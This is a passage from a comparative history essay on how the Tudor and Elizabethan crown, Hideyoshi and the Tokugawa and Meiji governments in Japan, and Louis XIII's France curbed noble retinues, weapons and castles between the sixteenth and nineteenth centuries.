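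Dudley's use of licences in 1553 suggests that they had little value in a crisis. Edward fell ill in February, and Dudley planned to keep the king's Catholic half-sister Mary from the throne and give it to Lady Jane Grey, who married Dudley's son Guildford in May. In the last months of the reign the government issued fifteen licences, mostly to members of the royal household with ties to the Dudleys. Dudley's sons John and Robert received licences for 100 and 50 men on 17 June, the day after the king settled the crown on Jane. Five others received theirs on 4 July, two days before Edward died.

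Loades thinks Dudley was again worried about popular unrest, since licensed retinues gave no protection against a hostile group of nobles. McKelvie thinks he was building a party for a possible civil war, and the dates and names fit that reading better. John Dudley's new licence, for instance, repeated the terms of one he had received three years earlier, which nobody seems to have cancelled. It added little, so its main purpose may have been to show whose side he was on.

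Whatever Dudley intended, the licences did not save him. Mary called on friends, neighbours, kinsmen and fellow Catholics in East Anglia and the Thames Valley. They already knew one another, and many had been attached to her household or to the Howard family for years. Dudley surrendered without a battle, and Jane's reign lasted nine days. A man licensed on 4 July had about two weeks to find retainers and win their loyalty. The licence removed a legal obstacle to recruiting, but a following usually also depended on land, kinship and shared religion.

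The crown also knew little about how licence-holders used their permission. Many licences forbade them to take the king's own servants, and 99 of the 138 pardoned earlier offences, which suggests that some holders had already been breaking the law. Only one licence, given in 1562 to John Leweston as captain of Portland castle, is known to have required a yearly list of retainers' names. It went to the assize judges, who could replace men they thought unworthy. It is not clear that Leweston ever sent a list, and none survives for any of the licences.

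### From retinue to militia

McKelvie concludes that Elizabeth I, not Henry VII, was the English monarch most opposed to noble retaining. In January 1572 she issued a proclamation that blamed illegal retainers for corrupt lawsuits, riots and rebellion and threatened to enforce the old statutes. At about the same time her chief minister, William Cecil, had a list drawn up of every licence granted since the start of her sister Mary's reign. She then granted only two more licences, in 1575 and 1585. The earl of Shrewsbury asked for one in 1592 and apparently did not get it.

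Yet Elizabeth hardly used the courts. McKelvie has found no prosecution for illegal retaining in her reign, and she admitted in a second proclamation in 1583 that nobody had carried out the first. Some lords did respond to the second. Viscount Montague dismissed a retainer that year, and the earl of Hertford had all his retainers listed by county, presumably to check that he was within the law. These two cases, among dozens of peers, show that the law could lead a cautious lord to bring his retinue into line, but not how many lords did so.

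The larger change was in how the crown raised men. Two statutes of 1558 updated subjects' duty to defend the realm. One set what horses, armour and weapons people had to keep according to their wealth, and the other punished those who missed musters, where officials counted and inspected the county's men. From 1573 counties picked some of these men for regular drill, in units that became known as the trained bands. The queen appointed a lord lieutenant to command a county's forces. These appointments were occasional until 1585, when they became general as war with Spain approached.

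Most lords lieutenant were noblemen, so the new system often put the same families in charge of the same counties. But a lord lieutenant led the militia under the queen's commission, which she could give to somebody else. He could call out far more men than any licence had allowed, but they owed him no service as their lord. In the terms of the earlier example of the invented lord Aldric, the crown took command of the county's soldiers while its subjects kept possession of many of the weapons.

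The change was gradual. As late as March 1590, the government excused noblemen's retainers from county musters, probably because it expected them to fight in their lords' companies. The government still wanted those companies while it was building the force that would make them unnecessary.

Two risings tested how much force nobles could still raise against the crown. In November 1569 the earls of Northumberland and Westmorland, both Catholics, rebelled in the north of England and gathered several thousand men. Northumberland, Thomas Percy, was one of the few people ever licensed to keep 200 retainers, under a licence Mary I granted him in 1558. The rebels took Durham and besieged Barnard Castle, which Sir George Bowes held for the queen. A larger royal army then marched north, and in December the earls fled to Scotland without fighting it.

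The retaining laws had not stopped the earls from gathering a following. Bowes had dozens of the earls' retainers in custody at Durham in January 1570, but none seems to have been charged with illegal retaining. The government punished the rebels for rebellion instead, executing several hundred. In 1574 Elizabeth was still asking the president of the Council of the North to look into unlawful retaining in the north, because many "ignorant people" had followed the rebel leaders as their servants.

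Robert Devereux, earl of Essex, had a much smaller force when he rebelled on 8 February 1601, after a failed campaign in Ireland had lost him the queen's favour. He led about 300 friends and followers into London, many of them gentlemen or soldiers who had served under him. He hoped that the citizens would rise and that a city sheriff would bring him men from the trained bands, but nobody came. Royal forces surrounded his house, he surrendered that night, and he was beheaded less than three weeks later.

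The contrast between Mary's success in 1553 and these two failures is weak evidence that noble retinues had lost their power in between, because other circumstances also differed. Mary had a strong claim to the throne, and Dudley's fellow councillors deserted him, whereas Elizabeth's council held together on both later occasions. Essex also planned badly and had fallen out with most of the people who could have helped him. The rising of 1569 is the better test, because the earls had land, old loyalties and a popular religious cause. It suggests that a regional lord could still start a rebellion but could not win one against a united government that could raise a bigger army.

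James I gave his kinsman the duke of Lennox a licence to keep retainers in 1603, as a mark of favour. In 1628 parliament repealed the retaining statutes as part of a long list in a general act that kept some old laws and removed others. McKelvie thinks they were repealed because retaining no longer seemed dangerous. MPs that year were more worried about the king's soldiers than about the lords' men, and the same parliament passed the Petition of Right, which protested against Charles I's lodging of troops in private houses.

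The statutes only partly explain that change. They gave kings a legal reason to punish a particular lord, and a cautious nobleman might want permission before keeping a large following. But the courts seldom collected the fines, and there were apparently no prosecutions in the decades when retaining lost its importance. The militia probably mattered more, because it gave the crown men it did not have to borrow from a lord. Cost was also a factor, since retainers and large households were expensive at a time of rising prices, and the crown too had found in 1552 that it could not pay for permanent troops. The effect of fashion is harder to judge. Elizabeth liked her nobles to spend time at court, where a man could win office without bringing an armed following. No one has yet made a full study of retaining in her reign, so any estimate of how much each cause contributed is partly guesswork.

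Noble military power also outlasted the laws against it. Peers raised regiments for both sides when civil war broke out in 1642. The historian John Adamson dates the collapse of that power to the 1650s, after which the nobility was so weak militarily that removing James II in 1688 took a foreign army, brought over by William of Orange.

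## Japan: the sword hunt and control of the great lords, 1585 to 1877

Japan's great lords, the daimyo, kept their own armies until 1871, more than two centuries after English peers had lost their military power. Yet the daimyo fought no wars against one another between 1615 and the 1860s. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the general who reunited the country, ordered farmers to hand over their weapons. This sword hunt did not apply to the daimyo. Foreign writers often trace the long peace to it, but they overestimate how many weapons it took.

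Before Hideyoshi, rival lords had been at war for more than a hundred years. Farmers commonly owned weapons and used them to defend their villages or to fight for a lord who called them up. Hideyoshi was said to be a foot soldier's son, and he rose by serving the warlord Oda Nobunaga. In his *Letter to the Viceroy of the Indies*, written to the Portuguese governor at Goa in 1591, he complained that bands of warriors had long defied the court's orders and boasted that everyone now obeyed him.

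### The edict of 1588

Hideyoshi dated the edict the eighth day of the seventh month, which fell in late August. Its first article forbade farmers in every province to own swords, short swords, bows, spears, firearms or any other weapon. He said that farmers with weapons they did not need were harder to tax and more likely to rebel, and that when they were punished, their fields produced no crop. Provincial lords and their officials therefore had to collect all the weapons and send them to him.

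In the second article, Hideyoshi promises to use the swords for nails and bolts in a great image of the Buddha, which he says will benefit the farmers in this life and the next. The third article tells farmers that they and their descendants will prosper if they own only farm tools and devote themselves to their fields and silkworms. It compares Hideyoshi with Yao, a legendary ruler of China who brought peace and then had swords made into farm tools.

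Some people doubted the religious explanation from the start. Nine days after the date of the edict, a diarist at the Kōfukuji temple in Nara recorded the promise about the Buddha and added that the real purpose was rumoured to be preventing uprisings. The edict's first article had stated this purpose to the lords who received it.

Historians disagree about which lords received Hideyoshi's sword hunt edict. Hisashi Fujiki thought that Hideyoshi sent it to almost all the territory he then controlled. Hirofumi Yamamoto argued that he aimed it mainly at the lords of Kyushu, the large southern island, after a revolt there. Yabe (2021), in *The Purpose and Process of Creating the Sword Hunting Order*, narrows the range further. When the emperor visited Hideyoshi's palace in Kyoto in the spring of 1588, 28 lords swore to obey Hideyoshi. Only one of them is known to have received the edict. The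 other lords who received it came mainly from western Japan and had missed the ceremony. Yabe concludes that Hideyoshi used the edict to show these lords that they were subordinate to him and to hold them responsible for order in their own provinces.

Yabe's argument explains why the edict gives its orders to lords and officials, but it relies on which family archives hold a copy, and other copies may have been lost. The hunt also reached places outside his list. Maeda Toshiie, one of the lords who had sworn the oath, collected swords that November, although he is not known to have received the edict. Yabe suggests that he had heard about it from others. In one county of Kaga province, with about 3,400 households, officials took 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 700 daggers, according to Samurai Archives' *Sword Hunt*. That is nearly one blade per household, so in some places the collection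 was thorough.

Hideyoshi had already disarmed the powerful monks of Mount Kōya, a large Buddhist monastery south of Osaka. In 1585 they signed an oath in blood to give up their weapons and devote themselves to prayer. He confirmed the monastery's lands and gave it 10,000 koku of rice to rebuild its main hall. A koku is about 180 litres, roughly what one person ate in a year. Farmers were promised help in the next life for their swords, but got no such payment.

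### What the hunt left behind

The popular version of what followed comes largely from Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, whose 1979 book argued that the Japanese gave up guns for over two hundred years after 1637. American supporters of gun control have used his account to present Japan as a success, while David Kopel, a gun-rights advocate, has used it to argue that only a dictatorship could have made people give up guns.

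Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, corrects this account, drawing on the work of Fujiki and another Japanese historian, Kōichi Takei. The edict's first article bans every kind of weapon, but the second mentions only swords and short swords, and in practice officials concentrated on these. Hideyoshi also mentioned only swords and short swords when he wrote to the Kyushu lord Ryūzōji Masaie that autumn about weapons taken from farmers. Other orders allowed farmers to keep guns for shooting the boar, deer and monkeys that ate their crops. Hideyoshi banned firing guns in three areas near his castle, but people there could still own them.

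The hunt's main effect, on this view, was to limit who could wear swords in public. A warrior wore a long and a short sword as the sign of his rank. Farmers needed permission to do the same, though some wore short swords without it. Hideyoshi strengthened the division between warriors and farmers in 1591 with an order against changing status. Villages had to expel former soldiers who had settled among them as farmers since the previous summer. The authorities would punish the whole village if it hid one, and could do the same if a farmer left his fields for trade or paid labour.

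The Tokugawa family, who ruled as shoguns (military rulers) from 1603 to 1867, continued this policy but had no single national rule on weapons. In 1683 their city of Edo, now Tokyo, banned townspeople from carrying long swords at all, though they could still carry short ones. In 1619 the lord of Akita, in the north, forbade commoners to wear long versions of the short sword, red lacquered scabbards, certain hairstyles and a kind of drooping moustache. These rules helped officials tell warriors from commoners and pick out flashily dressed outlaws. Hosokawa Tadatoshi, lord of Kumamoto in Kyushu, instead ordered farmers to wear short swords in 1633 and fined those who did not.

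Local records show that Japan had not given up the gun. Hosokawa's officials found that farmers in the main parts of his domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In 1687 the farmers of Matsumoto, in the central mountains, had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain in Kyushu owned 436 in 1745 and 586 in 1836. These figures cover only a few places, some of them mountain districts where people lived partly by hunting, so they cannot give a national total.

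The number in Kumamoto rose by a third between the two counts even though the largest rural revolt of the Tokugawa period had broken out nearby. In the winter of 1637 an estimated 14,000 farmers in Shimabara and Amakusa, in western Kyushu, rose against their lords. The shogun's commanders needed cannon and about 120,000 men to defeat them, and killed most of the rebels and their families. Afterwards the lord responsible for Amakusa took 324 guns and 1,450 swords and short swords from the survivors. The shogun then removed him for failing to prevent the revolt. His successor, Yamazaki Ieharu, gave the weapons back as soon as he took office in 1639.

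Enomoto does not explain why Yamazaki did so. Yamazaki may have thought that farmers needed guns to protect their crops, and that a district with so few people left was no longer dangerous. But a new lord sent to restore order would hardly have armed the survivors of a rebellion if the shogunate had wanted a countryside without weapons.

Japanese households lost most of their weapons only after the Second World War. American occupation authorities ordered the collection over the objections of the Japanese government, and by March 1946 the police had gathered 897,786 Japanese swords and 384,212 hunting rifles. Japan's present gun law grew out of that programme.

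### Why villages stopped fighting

If farmers kept their weapons, something else must explain why they used them on one another so much less than their grandparents had. Enomoto suggests several causes, the first being that Hideyoshi's government began to hear disputes between villages and to punish those that took up arms. Villages had often fought over water for rice fields, or over the right to cut wood and grass on a mountain. *豊臣平和令と戦国社会* (Fujiki 1986), a study of Hideyoshi's peace orders, examines four such disputes from 1587 to 1592, two over water and two over mountain land, and then follows the ban on taking up arms through Tokugawa orders of the seventeenth century.

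In 1610 the shogunate forbade farmers to use bows, spears or guns in disputes over land or water, and threatened to kill everyone in any village that disobeyed. Some villages that owned hundreds of weapons avoided fighting because they feared the government's response. Collective punishment also gave each farmer a reason to restrain his neighbours, which reduced the number of officials the shogunate needed.

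Villages also decided who could use guns, although a farmer's gun legally belonged to the lord, whose officials kept a register. When a man in one village asked to keep his gun for another year, his neighbours thought him selfish and gave it to someone they trusted more. Another village sealed an unused gun so that no one could fire it. Villagers had to tell the domain when they wanted to repair or replace a gun. This system began to fail in the nineteenth century, when more people lost their land and some of them became outlaws with unregistered guns.

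Farmers also had less need of weapons once a lord's men dealt with robbers. During the civil wars, a village that could not defend itself might lose its harvest to robbers or to a neighboring village.

Lords and farmers seem to have reached an unspoken agreement about guns as well. Villagers protesting against taxes sometimes fired guns as signals, but they did not shoot at the lord's men. Lords seldom shot at protesters, partly because the shogunate restricted it and partly because farmers might stop accepting the rule of a lord who fired on them. The Shimabara rebellion was one of the few exceptions.

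These explanations are compatible, but the evidence does not show how much each one mattered. Much of it consists of single cases, and the end of the civil wars would probably have reduced violence between villages under almost any law. Personal violence continued. A record from the Edo magistrate's office in the later seventeenth century lists about 300 deaths and injuries, some 250 of them from blades. Of the hundred or so cases where clerks described the weapon, about seventy involved short swords, which townspeople could lawfully wear.

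### The ban on wars between lords

The daimyo were a different problem because they had their own armies, castles and large territories, called domains. Hideyoshi's edict made them collect other people's weapons but did not cover their own. He restrained them by claiming the right to judge their quarrels and attacking those who refused his judgment.

He made this claim against the Shimazu, who ruled Satsuma at the southern end of Kyushu and were close to conquering the whole island. Their rivals, the Ōtomo, asked Hideyoshi for help. In November 1585, according to the University of Tokyo's *Hideyoshi's Demand of Hostages, 1592*, he wrote to Shimazu Yoshihisa in the emperor's name, ordering him to stop fighting while Hideyoshi settled the borders of Kyushu. The Shimazu replied that they were only defending themselves. The next year Hideyoshi offered them half of two more provinces, but they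 refused and invaded Ōtomo land.

Hideyoshi sent an army from 37 provinces, said to number 250,000, and the Shimazu surrendered in 1587. He let them keep Satsuma, nearly all of neighbouring Ōsumi and part of a third province. This was less than he had offered, but generous for a beaten enemy. In 1590 he marched on the Hōjō, the strongest lords in eastern Japan, and destroyed their power. The northern lords then submitted.

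Many histories, including Nippon.com's *Toyotomi Hideyoshi's Japan*, describe these campaigns as the enforcement of a general edict against war between daimyo. Fujiki first proposed in 1978 that Hideyoshi had issued such an edict. Matsumoto's (2018) study of politics in eastern Japan, *下野佐野氏天徳寺宝衍と織豊政権の関東「惣無事」*, lists the five elements that historians usually attribute to it: Hideyoshi ordered both sides to stop fighting, confirmed each side's possession of the land it then held, heard their arguments, fixed the border and punished anyone who disobeyed.

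Fujii (2010), in *A General Peace Prevailed, but No Order for a General Peace*, rejects the theory that Hideyoshi issued a standing law for a general peace. He reexamined the letter in which Fujiki first found the phrase "general peace" and other cases where Hideyoshi used it. Each use concerned a particular dispute and a limited period, and some events do not fit a standing law. Yabe reports that historians now tend to agree with Fujii.

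The correction would have made little difference to the Shimazu, who received a direct order and then faced a very large army, but it matters for understanding how the peace came about. Hideyoshi dealt with one conflict at a time and usually offered terms before fighting, rather than announcing a rule to the whole country and waiting for lords to obey it, as French kings had done with their ordinances on private war. Each surrender added to the army he could take to the next dispute.

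That army came largely from the lords. In 1591 Hideyoshi required each daimyo to report the yield of his land in koku, and set the number of soldiers each owed in proportion to that yield. The next year he used this system to send about 150,000 men to Korea. The lords were no longer free to fight each other and had to fight where Hideyoshi sent them, but they still owned the weapons and led the men.

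The peace also depended on Hideyoshi personally. He died in 1598, leaving a five-year-old heir, and the lords soon divided into two camps. Tokugawa Ieyasu led one camp, defeated the other at Sekigahara in October 1600, and became shogun in 1603. He destroyed Hideyoshi's family in 1615, at the siege of Osaka castle.

### Castles and repairs

Immediately after the siege, Ieyasu ordered each daimyo to keep only one castle in his domain. Hideyoshi had imposed the same rule on the Nanbu family in the north in 1590, but not on the rest of the country. Even after becoming shogun, Ieyasu had lacked the power to stop lords from building castles, according to *Bureaucracy and Army in Tokugawa Japan* (Fujii 1989).

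The one-castle rule hurt a daimyo's senior vassals most. They had held many of the smaller castles and could no longer act as independent military powers without them. The daimyo lost some fortifications but gained firmer control of his domain, which helps to explain why the lords complied. French kings also pulled down nobles' castles in the seventeenth century, but they did not leave a ruler in each region with the best castle.

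The shogunate allowed exceptions. The lord of Sendai, in the north, kept a second castle at Shiroishi, and Kumamoto kept one at Yatsushiro.

A month after the castle order, the shogunate issued a code for warrior houses that banned new castles and required a lord to get permission before repairing the one he had. The revised code of 1635 let lords mend towers and gates without permission. The shogun learned from repair requests which lords were strengthening their defences, and he could charge a lord he distrusted with breaking the rule.

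Fukushima Masanori was the most famous lord to lose his domain this way. He had received Hiroshima after Sekigahara. When a flood damaged the castle, he repaired it without waiting for permission, and the shogunate banished him in 1619, according to *Hiroshima Castle*, a guide from Japan's land ministry (MLIT). The Asano family then held Hiroshima until the end of Tokugawa rule. Repairing flood damage was unlikely to be preparation for war, so the shogun may have used the breach as an excuse to remove a powerful lord who had risen in Hideyoshi's service.

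Taking a castle from a lord could be dangerous, and the shogun used other lords to do it. In 1643 the shogunate removed Katō Akinari from Aizu, a large domain in the north, and sent five forces from nearby domains to occupy his castle. Sakai Tadakatsu, who led one of them, received his orders on 2 May and entered the castle twenty days later. The military code of 1633 required him to bring 730 gunners, archers, spearmen and horsemen, but he brought 914. He stayed until August, at a cost of about seventy per cent of his domain's yearly income. The shogunate provided only a daily rice ration for each soldier.

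Fujii found that lords on this duty usually brought nearly twice as many men as the code required, perhaps to show loyalty or to be safe if the dispossessed lord's men resisted. A lord who thought of defying the shogun could therefore expect his neighbours to arrive first, with more men than the code required.

### Families in Edo

Hideyoshi had also held hostages. After the Shimazu surrendered, he required members of their family and the families of their chief vassals to live in Kyoto. An order of November 1591 divided them into three groups, each taking a turn of seven months, and forbade the families to change turns by private agreement. Shimazu Yoshihisa had to send a grandchild, and others had to send sons. Lords had exchanged hostages for centuries to secure promises, and Hideyoshi had once sent his own mother to Ieyasu.

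The Tokugawa made this permanent. Daimyo had to live in Edo every other year, and their wives and children had to stay there all the time. The University of Tokyo's editor calls the families' residence "a survival in a polite form" of hostage-taking. The code of 1635 made the lords' own attendance a formal duty, though most daimyo already did this. In the 1640s the shogun extended the duty to his hereditary vassals. A lord also had to keep a fixed part of his forces in Edo, close to the shogun's own troops. The journeys and the second household were expensive, which left lords less money for guns.

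These controls also slowed the shogunate's response to the Shimabara revolt. The code of 1635 forbade lords to send troops outside their domains without instructions, even in an emergency. When the revolt began, all the lords of Kyushu were in Edo except the lord of Satsuma, who was ill. The shogunate had officials but no army in Kyushu, and the rebels had time to establish themselves before anyone attacked them. The shogunate later allowed lords to march against a rising after consulting their neighbours, and had nearby lords alternate their stays in Edo so that one of each pair was always at home.

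The shogunate needed the lords because its power outside its own territory was limited. It collected no regular national tax and had no officials inside the more than two hundred domains. Each domain ran its own courts and administration, according to the University of Tokyo's *Documents Concerning the Shimadzu Barony, 1603-1640*, though the shogun could take a domain from its lord for a serious offence. The shogun had the strongest army in Japan, but Fujii judges it too small to keep order across the whole country.

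It is hard to tell which restraint mattered most, because they all applied to the same lords at the same time. The residence requirement probably did more than the castle rules, because a lord whose family lived in Edo always had a reason to avoid war, while castle repairs came up only occasionally. But both depended on the shogun's ability to gather more men than any likely alliance of lords.

When the shogunate lost its ability to control the lords in the 1860s, the domains still had their armies. In 1862 it relaxed the residence rule and let the lords' families go home. Six years later, troops from Satsuma and Chōshū overthrew it in the name of the emperor. The Mōri family, who ruled Chōshū, had lost Hiroshima to Fukushima after Sekigahara, and the Shimazu of Satsuma had also fought on the losing side. For 250 years the Tokugawa had controlled how such families used their armies without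 taking the armies away, so the families could use them against the shogun within a few years of the controls weakening.

### The buy-out of 1871 to 1877

The new Meiji government, named after the emperor's reign, began with the same weakness. It had won with the armies of a few domains and had almost no troops of its own. In 1869 the daimyo formally returned their lands to the emperor but stayed on as governors. In 1871 the government brought about 10,000 men from the domains of Satsuma, Chōshū and Tosa to Tokyo as an imperial guard. That August, with these troops in the capital, it abolished all 261 domains and replaced them with prefectures under officials it appointed.

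No daimyo fought to keep his domain. The government let each keep a tenth of his domain's revenue as private income, which for many was a better living than before, because they no longer had to pay warriors or fund a domain government. Many domains were close to bankruptcy by 1871, and the government also took over their debts.

The warriors were harder to satisfy. There were about 400,000 warrior households, and most lived on a hereditary stipend from their lord. Their ancestors had lived on the land until the civil wars centuries earlier, when lords gathered them around their castles and began to pay many of them in rice. This made them easier to disarm in the nineteenth century, because warriors paid in rice had no estates from which to resist. When the domains disappeared, the central government had to pay the stipends, which took up about a third of its spending. In 1873 it introduced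 conscription and no longer needed hereditary soldiers.

The government first taxed the stipends and offered cash to those who would give them up. In August 1876 it made the exchange compulsory. Some 313,000 people received bonds worth about 174 million yen, nearly three times the government's yearly revenue. The bonds paid interest from the start, but the government would repay the principal only over thirty years, in an order decided by lot.

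| Interest rate | Recipients | Average bond per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent (largest stipends) | 519 | about 60,500 yen |
| 6 per cent | 15,377 | about 1,630 yen |
| 7 per cent (smallest stipends) | 262,317 | about 415 yen |
| 10 per cent (stipends that holders had been free to sell) | 35,304 | about 265 yen |

The terms were proportionally more generous to small stipends. The smallest became bonds worth fourteen years' income at 7 per cent, so the yearly interest almost equalled the old payment. The largest became bonds worth five years' income at 5 per cent, which cut the yearly payment by three-quarters. But earlier cuts had already left the small stipends very low. A bond of 415 yen paid about 29 yen a year, less than a labourer earned, while a former daimyo could live comfortably on the interest from his.

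In the same year the government banned everyone except soldiers, police and officials in uniform from wearing swords. Like Hideyoshi's edict, the ban restricted the public display of weapons. Enomoto points out that former warriors could still keep their swords at home and even carry them in a bag. An 1872 rule had also let civilians own military firearms under licence. But the ban removed the public sign of the former warriors' rank just as they lost their income, and small groups of them rebelled that autumn in Kumamoto, Akizuki and Hagi.

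The largest rising came from Satsuma, one of the domains that had created the new government. Warriors there were less concentrated in the castle town than elsewhere, and many still lived in the countryside, where local men could organise them. Their leader, Saigō Takamori, had helped force through the abolition of the domains in 1871 and left the government two years later. In February 1877, after his followers had seized weapons from government stores, he marched north with about 13,000 men.

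Saigō failed to take Kumamoto castle, where a garrison made up largely of conscripts held out for about fifty days. The government sent more than 60,000 men to the war, which ended when Saigō died in the last battle on 24 September. More than 6,000 men died on each side. The war cost the government about 42 million yen, a quarter of the face value of all the bonds it had issued to end the stipends.

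The rebellion suggests that the buy-out was not a complete solution, but most former warriors did not join it. Those who did came mainly from one region with its own leader, weapons and local organisation, and the bonds were only one of their grievances. The daimyo, who had each received far more, stayed loyal. In 1877 a group of daimyo and court nobles pooled their bonds to found a bank, which lent the government 15 million yen to fight Saigō.

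## France: castle demolition and the taking over of noble regiments, 1598 to 1690

Henry IV of France had to buy off his opponents while they were still fighting him, whereas the Meiji government had 10,000 troops in Tokyo when it bought out Japan's lords. Henry was a Protestant when he inherited the throne in 1589, during a long series of religious wars, and the Catholic League, a party led by the Guise family, refused to accept him. Nearly all the great towns sided with the League, according to the historian Stanley Leathes. Henry became a Catholic in 1593 and then began paying the League's leaders to submit.

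In 1595 Henry IV paid the war debts of the League's chief, the duke of Mayenne, and gave him back a provincial governorship, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The duke of Mercoeur, who held Brittany, did not submit until 1598, when the king invaded the province and offered him four million livres. Henry's finance minister, Sully, later put the cost of winning over all the League's leaders at about 32 million livres.

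The payments ended the war but left the nobles' military power much as it was. Under the bargain with Mercoeur, his daughter was to marry Henry's illegitimate son César, duke of Vendôme, who became governor of Brittany at the age of three. A Catholic assassin killed Henry in 1610. In 1614 Vendôme used his position in Brittany to rebel against Marie de Médicis, regent for Henry's young heir, Louis XIII.

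Henry had also left the Protestants, or Huguenots, armed. Since 1570 French kings had allowed them fortified towns as a guarantee of their safety, and the number had grown from four to about fifteen by 1577. According to *Une solution armée de coexistence*, a study of these strongholds, a secret warrant issued with the Edict of Nantes in 1598 let them keep every place they had held the previous summer.

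### The edict of 1626

In June 1626 Louis XIII arrested Vendôme over a plot against Cardinal Richelieu, who had joined the royal council in 1624 and now led it. The king then went to Nantes to meet the estates of Brittany, the province's assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners. There, on 31 July, he ordered the demolition of fortified towns and castles throughout the interior of France.

Louis XIII began the edict by explaining that his subjects had asked for the demolitions. In the Hanover Historical Texts Project's translation, *Edict of 1626 ordering the demolition of the feudal castles in France* (1995), he recalls requests from the estates of the kingdom, from assemblies of notables and from the estates of Brittany in 1614, the year of Vendôme's revolt. The full French text adds that all three orders in Brittany had just repeated the request. Because nobles had joined in asking, a lord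 who defended his walls could not easily claim to speak for the nobility. A garrisoned castle threatened neighbouring landowners as well as the king.

Louis also complained that he was paying for "useless garrisons" in the strongholds, and announced that he would cut the next year's ordinary taxes by 600,000 livres. People who paid for a garrison or lived beside one therefore had a reason to help his officials. He added that the strongholds sheltered men who disturbed the provinces "on the least provocation", so he could present demolition as protection for the people nearby, whose labour he would need for the work.

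Finally, the king spared places that guarded a frontier or were important for "other considerations of weight". His army kept the fortresses it needed against Spain, and their governors, who commanded some of the strongest garrisons in France, had no reason to resist the edict. Officials had to destroy old walls only as far as they thought necessary. These exceptions meant that fewer powerful people would oppose the edict, but they also let the king spare almost any castle he liked.

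### Thirteen demolitions around Foix

There seems to be no reliable national count of the places royal officials razed, so the best evidence is regional. *La démolition des châteaux de Mérens et de Montgailhard en 1638* (Pailhès, 2025) describes how the crown had thirteen castles and town walls pulled down in or just outside the county of Foix, in the Pyrenees, between 1613 and 1638. The first of these orders came fourteen years before the edict, and later ones named the places to be razed. The edict seems to have been more a statement of what the king would do when he had the chance than a law that officials applied everywhere.

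Local people did much of the demolition. In October 1632 Louis told the governor of Foix to demolish four castles using the forced labour of people who lived nearby, but to organise the work so that they had no reason to complain. Contractors did some of the rest. In 1635 a merchant took down the remaining walls of Le Mas-d'Azil, a Protestant town, for a fixed price.

Demolition could take years when the owners had friends at court. The king first ordered the Protestant town of Saverdun to destroy its new fortifications in 1622. The town sent a representative to the king, and the Protestant churches petitioned his council. The town made a token start in 1629, and the governor's men finished the demolition only in 1633.

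By the late 1630s cost had become the main reason for demolishing castles. In 1637 the council told the county of Foix to pay every year for garrisons in four mountain castles. The estates of Foix sent a deputy to argue that the soldiers were useless. To judge from the official record of the demolition, the king cancelled the charge in April 1638 and ordered two of the castles razed. The edict's exception for frontier castles might have saved them, since they stood near the border with Spain, with which France was at war, but they were old and in poor repair, and neither the king nor the county wanted to pay for them.

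When the king's commissioner read out the order at Mérens, one of the two, the villagers immediately promised to help, but the garrison refused. A soldier told him from the wall that the captain had gone to court to get the decision changed, and that he and his comrades would sooner be buried in the ruins than break their promise to hold the castle. The commissioner declared them rebels, forbade anyone to feed them and had a company of militia dig its way towards the wall. Two days later the seven men of the garrison came out, and he let them leave with their weapons and baggage. A contractor from Foix then demolished the castle in eight days, and its two small bronze cannon went to the royal castle at Foix.

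The captain of the other castle, Montgailhard, asked for compensation. He said he had repaired the place and had once kept fourteen soldiers there for three months at his own expense. He wanted three weeks to put his case to the king, but the commissioner refused.

Foix castle itself escaped demolition. In 1634 the governor told the town council that the king meant to demolish it, and most councillors were willing, probably because they were tired of the garrison. The local bishop hoped to use the stone of one of its three towers to rebuild his cathedral. The governor then sent the royal council a petition for keeping the castle from men he described as leading citizens, though they were some of the town's poorest craftsmen. Pailhès thinks the king was also easy to persuade, since the counts of Foix were his ancestors and the castle was the seat of his own authority there.

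Most of the thirteen were town walls or castles held by captains, and few were the homes of independent lords. Elsewhere, Richelieu did demolish the castles of great nobles. In 1629 he destroyed Blain and Josselin, the Breton castles of the Huguenot leader, the duke of Rohan (Muller 2019, *Le lys face aux armoiries*). According to Olivier Maurault, he also bought or exchanged lordships around his new château at Richelieu and razed their castles so that his own would outshine them. One was Champigny, which belonged to the Montpensier family, whose heiress, the king's niece, never forgave him.

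Two of the greatest lords kept their own fortresses. The duke of Bouillon held Sedan, a small principality on the north-eastern border. The prince of Condé, the king's cousin and Richelieu's most important ally, kept Montrond, in the middle of France, where the edict should have applied.

Official lists of condemned places are therefore a poor guide to which castles were demolished. After French troops occupied the duchy of Lorraine in 1633, Richelieu and a marshal sorted its strongholds into places to keep, places to raze and places to leave alone. Muller finds that officials received orders to demolish sixteen. They dismantled the castle at Forbach, but the one at Audun-le-Tiche was later restored and was not finally destroyed until the reign of Louis XIV. Boulay was first listed as a place to leave alone, but the duke of Lorraine's men captured it in 1635. The French retook it the next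 month and ordered its fortifications razed.

### Duels, Huguenot towns and Montmorency

Louis also tried to restrict how nobles used their weapons, and in February 1626 he issued a new edict against duels. Earlier edicts had set punishments so harsh that duellists' friends at court begged for mercy and usually got it. Louis therefore lowered the ordinary penalty to the loss of offices, pensions and a third of the offender's property, and swore never to pardon anyone. He kept the death penalty for men who killed their opponents or brought others to fight beside them. Provincial governors and the marshals of France were to settle quarrels over honour, much as medieval French kings had offered their courts to lords who wanted to fight private wars.

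François de Montmorency-Bouteville, a famous duellist, tested Louis XIII in May 1627 by fighting a duel in daylight in a Paris square. One of the seconds died. The king refused all pleas to spare Bouteville and had him beheaded in June.

The Huguenots were a much bigger threat, because they had towns, a fleet and a general in the duke of Rohan. According to Musée protestant's *The last religious wars (1621-1629)*, his brother Soubise occupied the islands off La Rochelle in 1625, then fled to England after a naval defeat. Two years later Louis besieged La Rochelle with about 30,000 men. Nobles supplied some of them. The duke of La Rochefoucauld, governor of Poitou, arrived with 1,500 mounted gentlemen, according to Collins (2012) in *The crucible, 1620s–1630s*. The town surrendered in October 1628, after hunger had killed most of its people.

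Louis made peace the next summer. The Huguenots kept their freedom of worship but lost all their fortified towns. The king held hostages from the towns until the walls were down, under the terms printed in Musée protestant's *Édit de Nîmes du 20 juillet 1629* (2014).

In 1632 the duke of Montmorency, governor of Languedoc and a relative of the executed duellist, joined a rebellion by the king's brother, Gaston of Orléans. Royal troops wounded and captured him at Castelnaudary in September. Louis had him beheaded at Toulouse on 30 October, two days after signing the order there to raze the four castles in and near Foix.

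### Richelieu's noble allies

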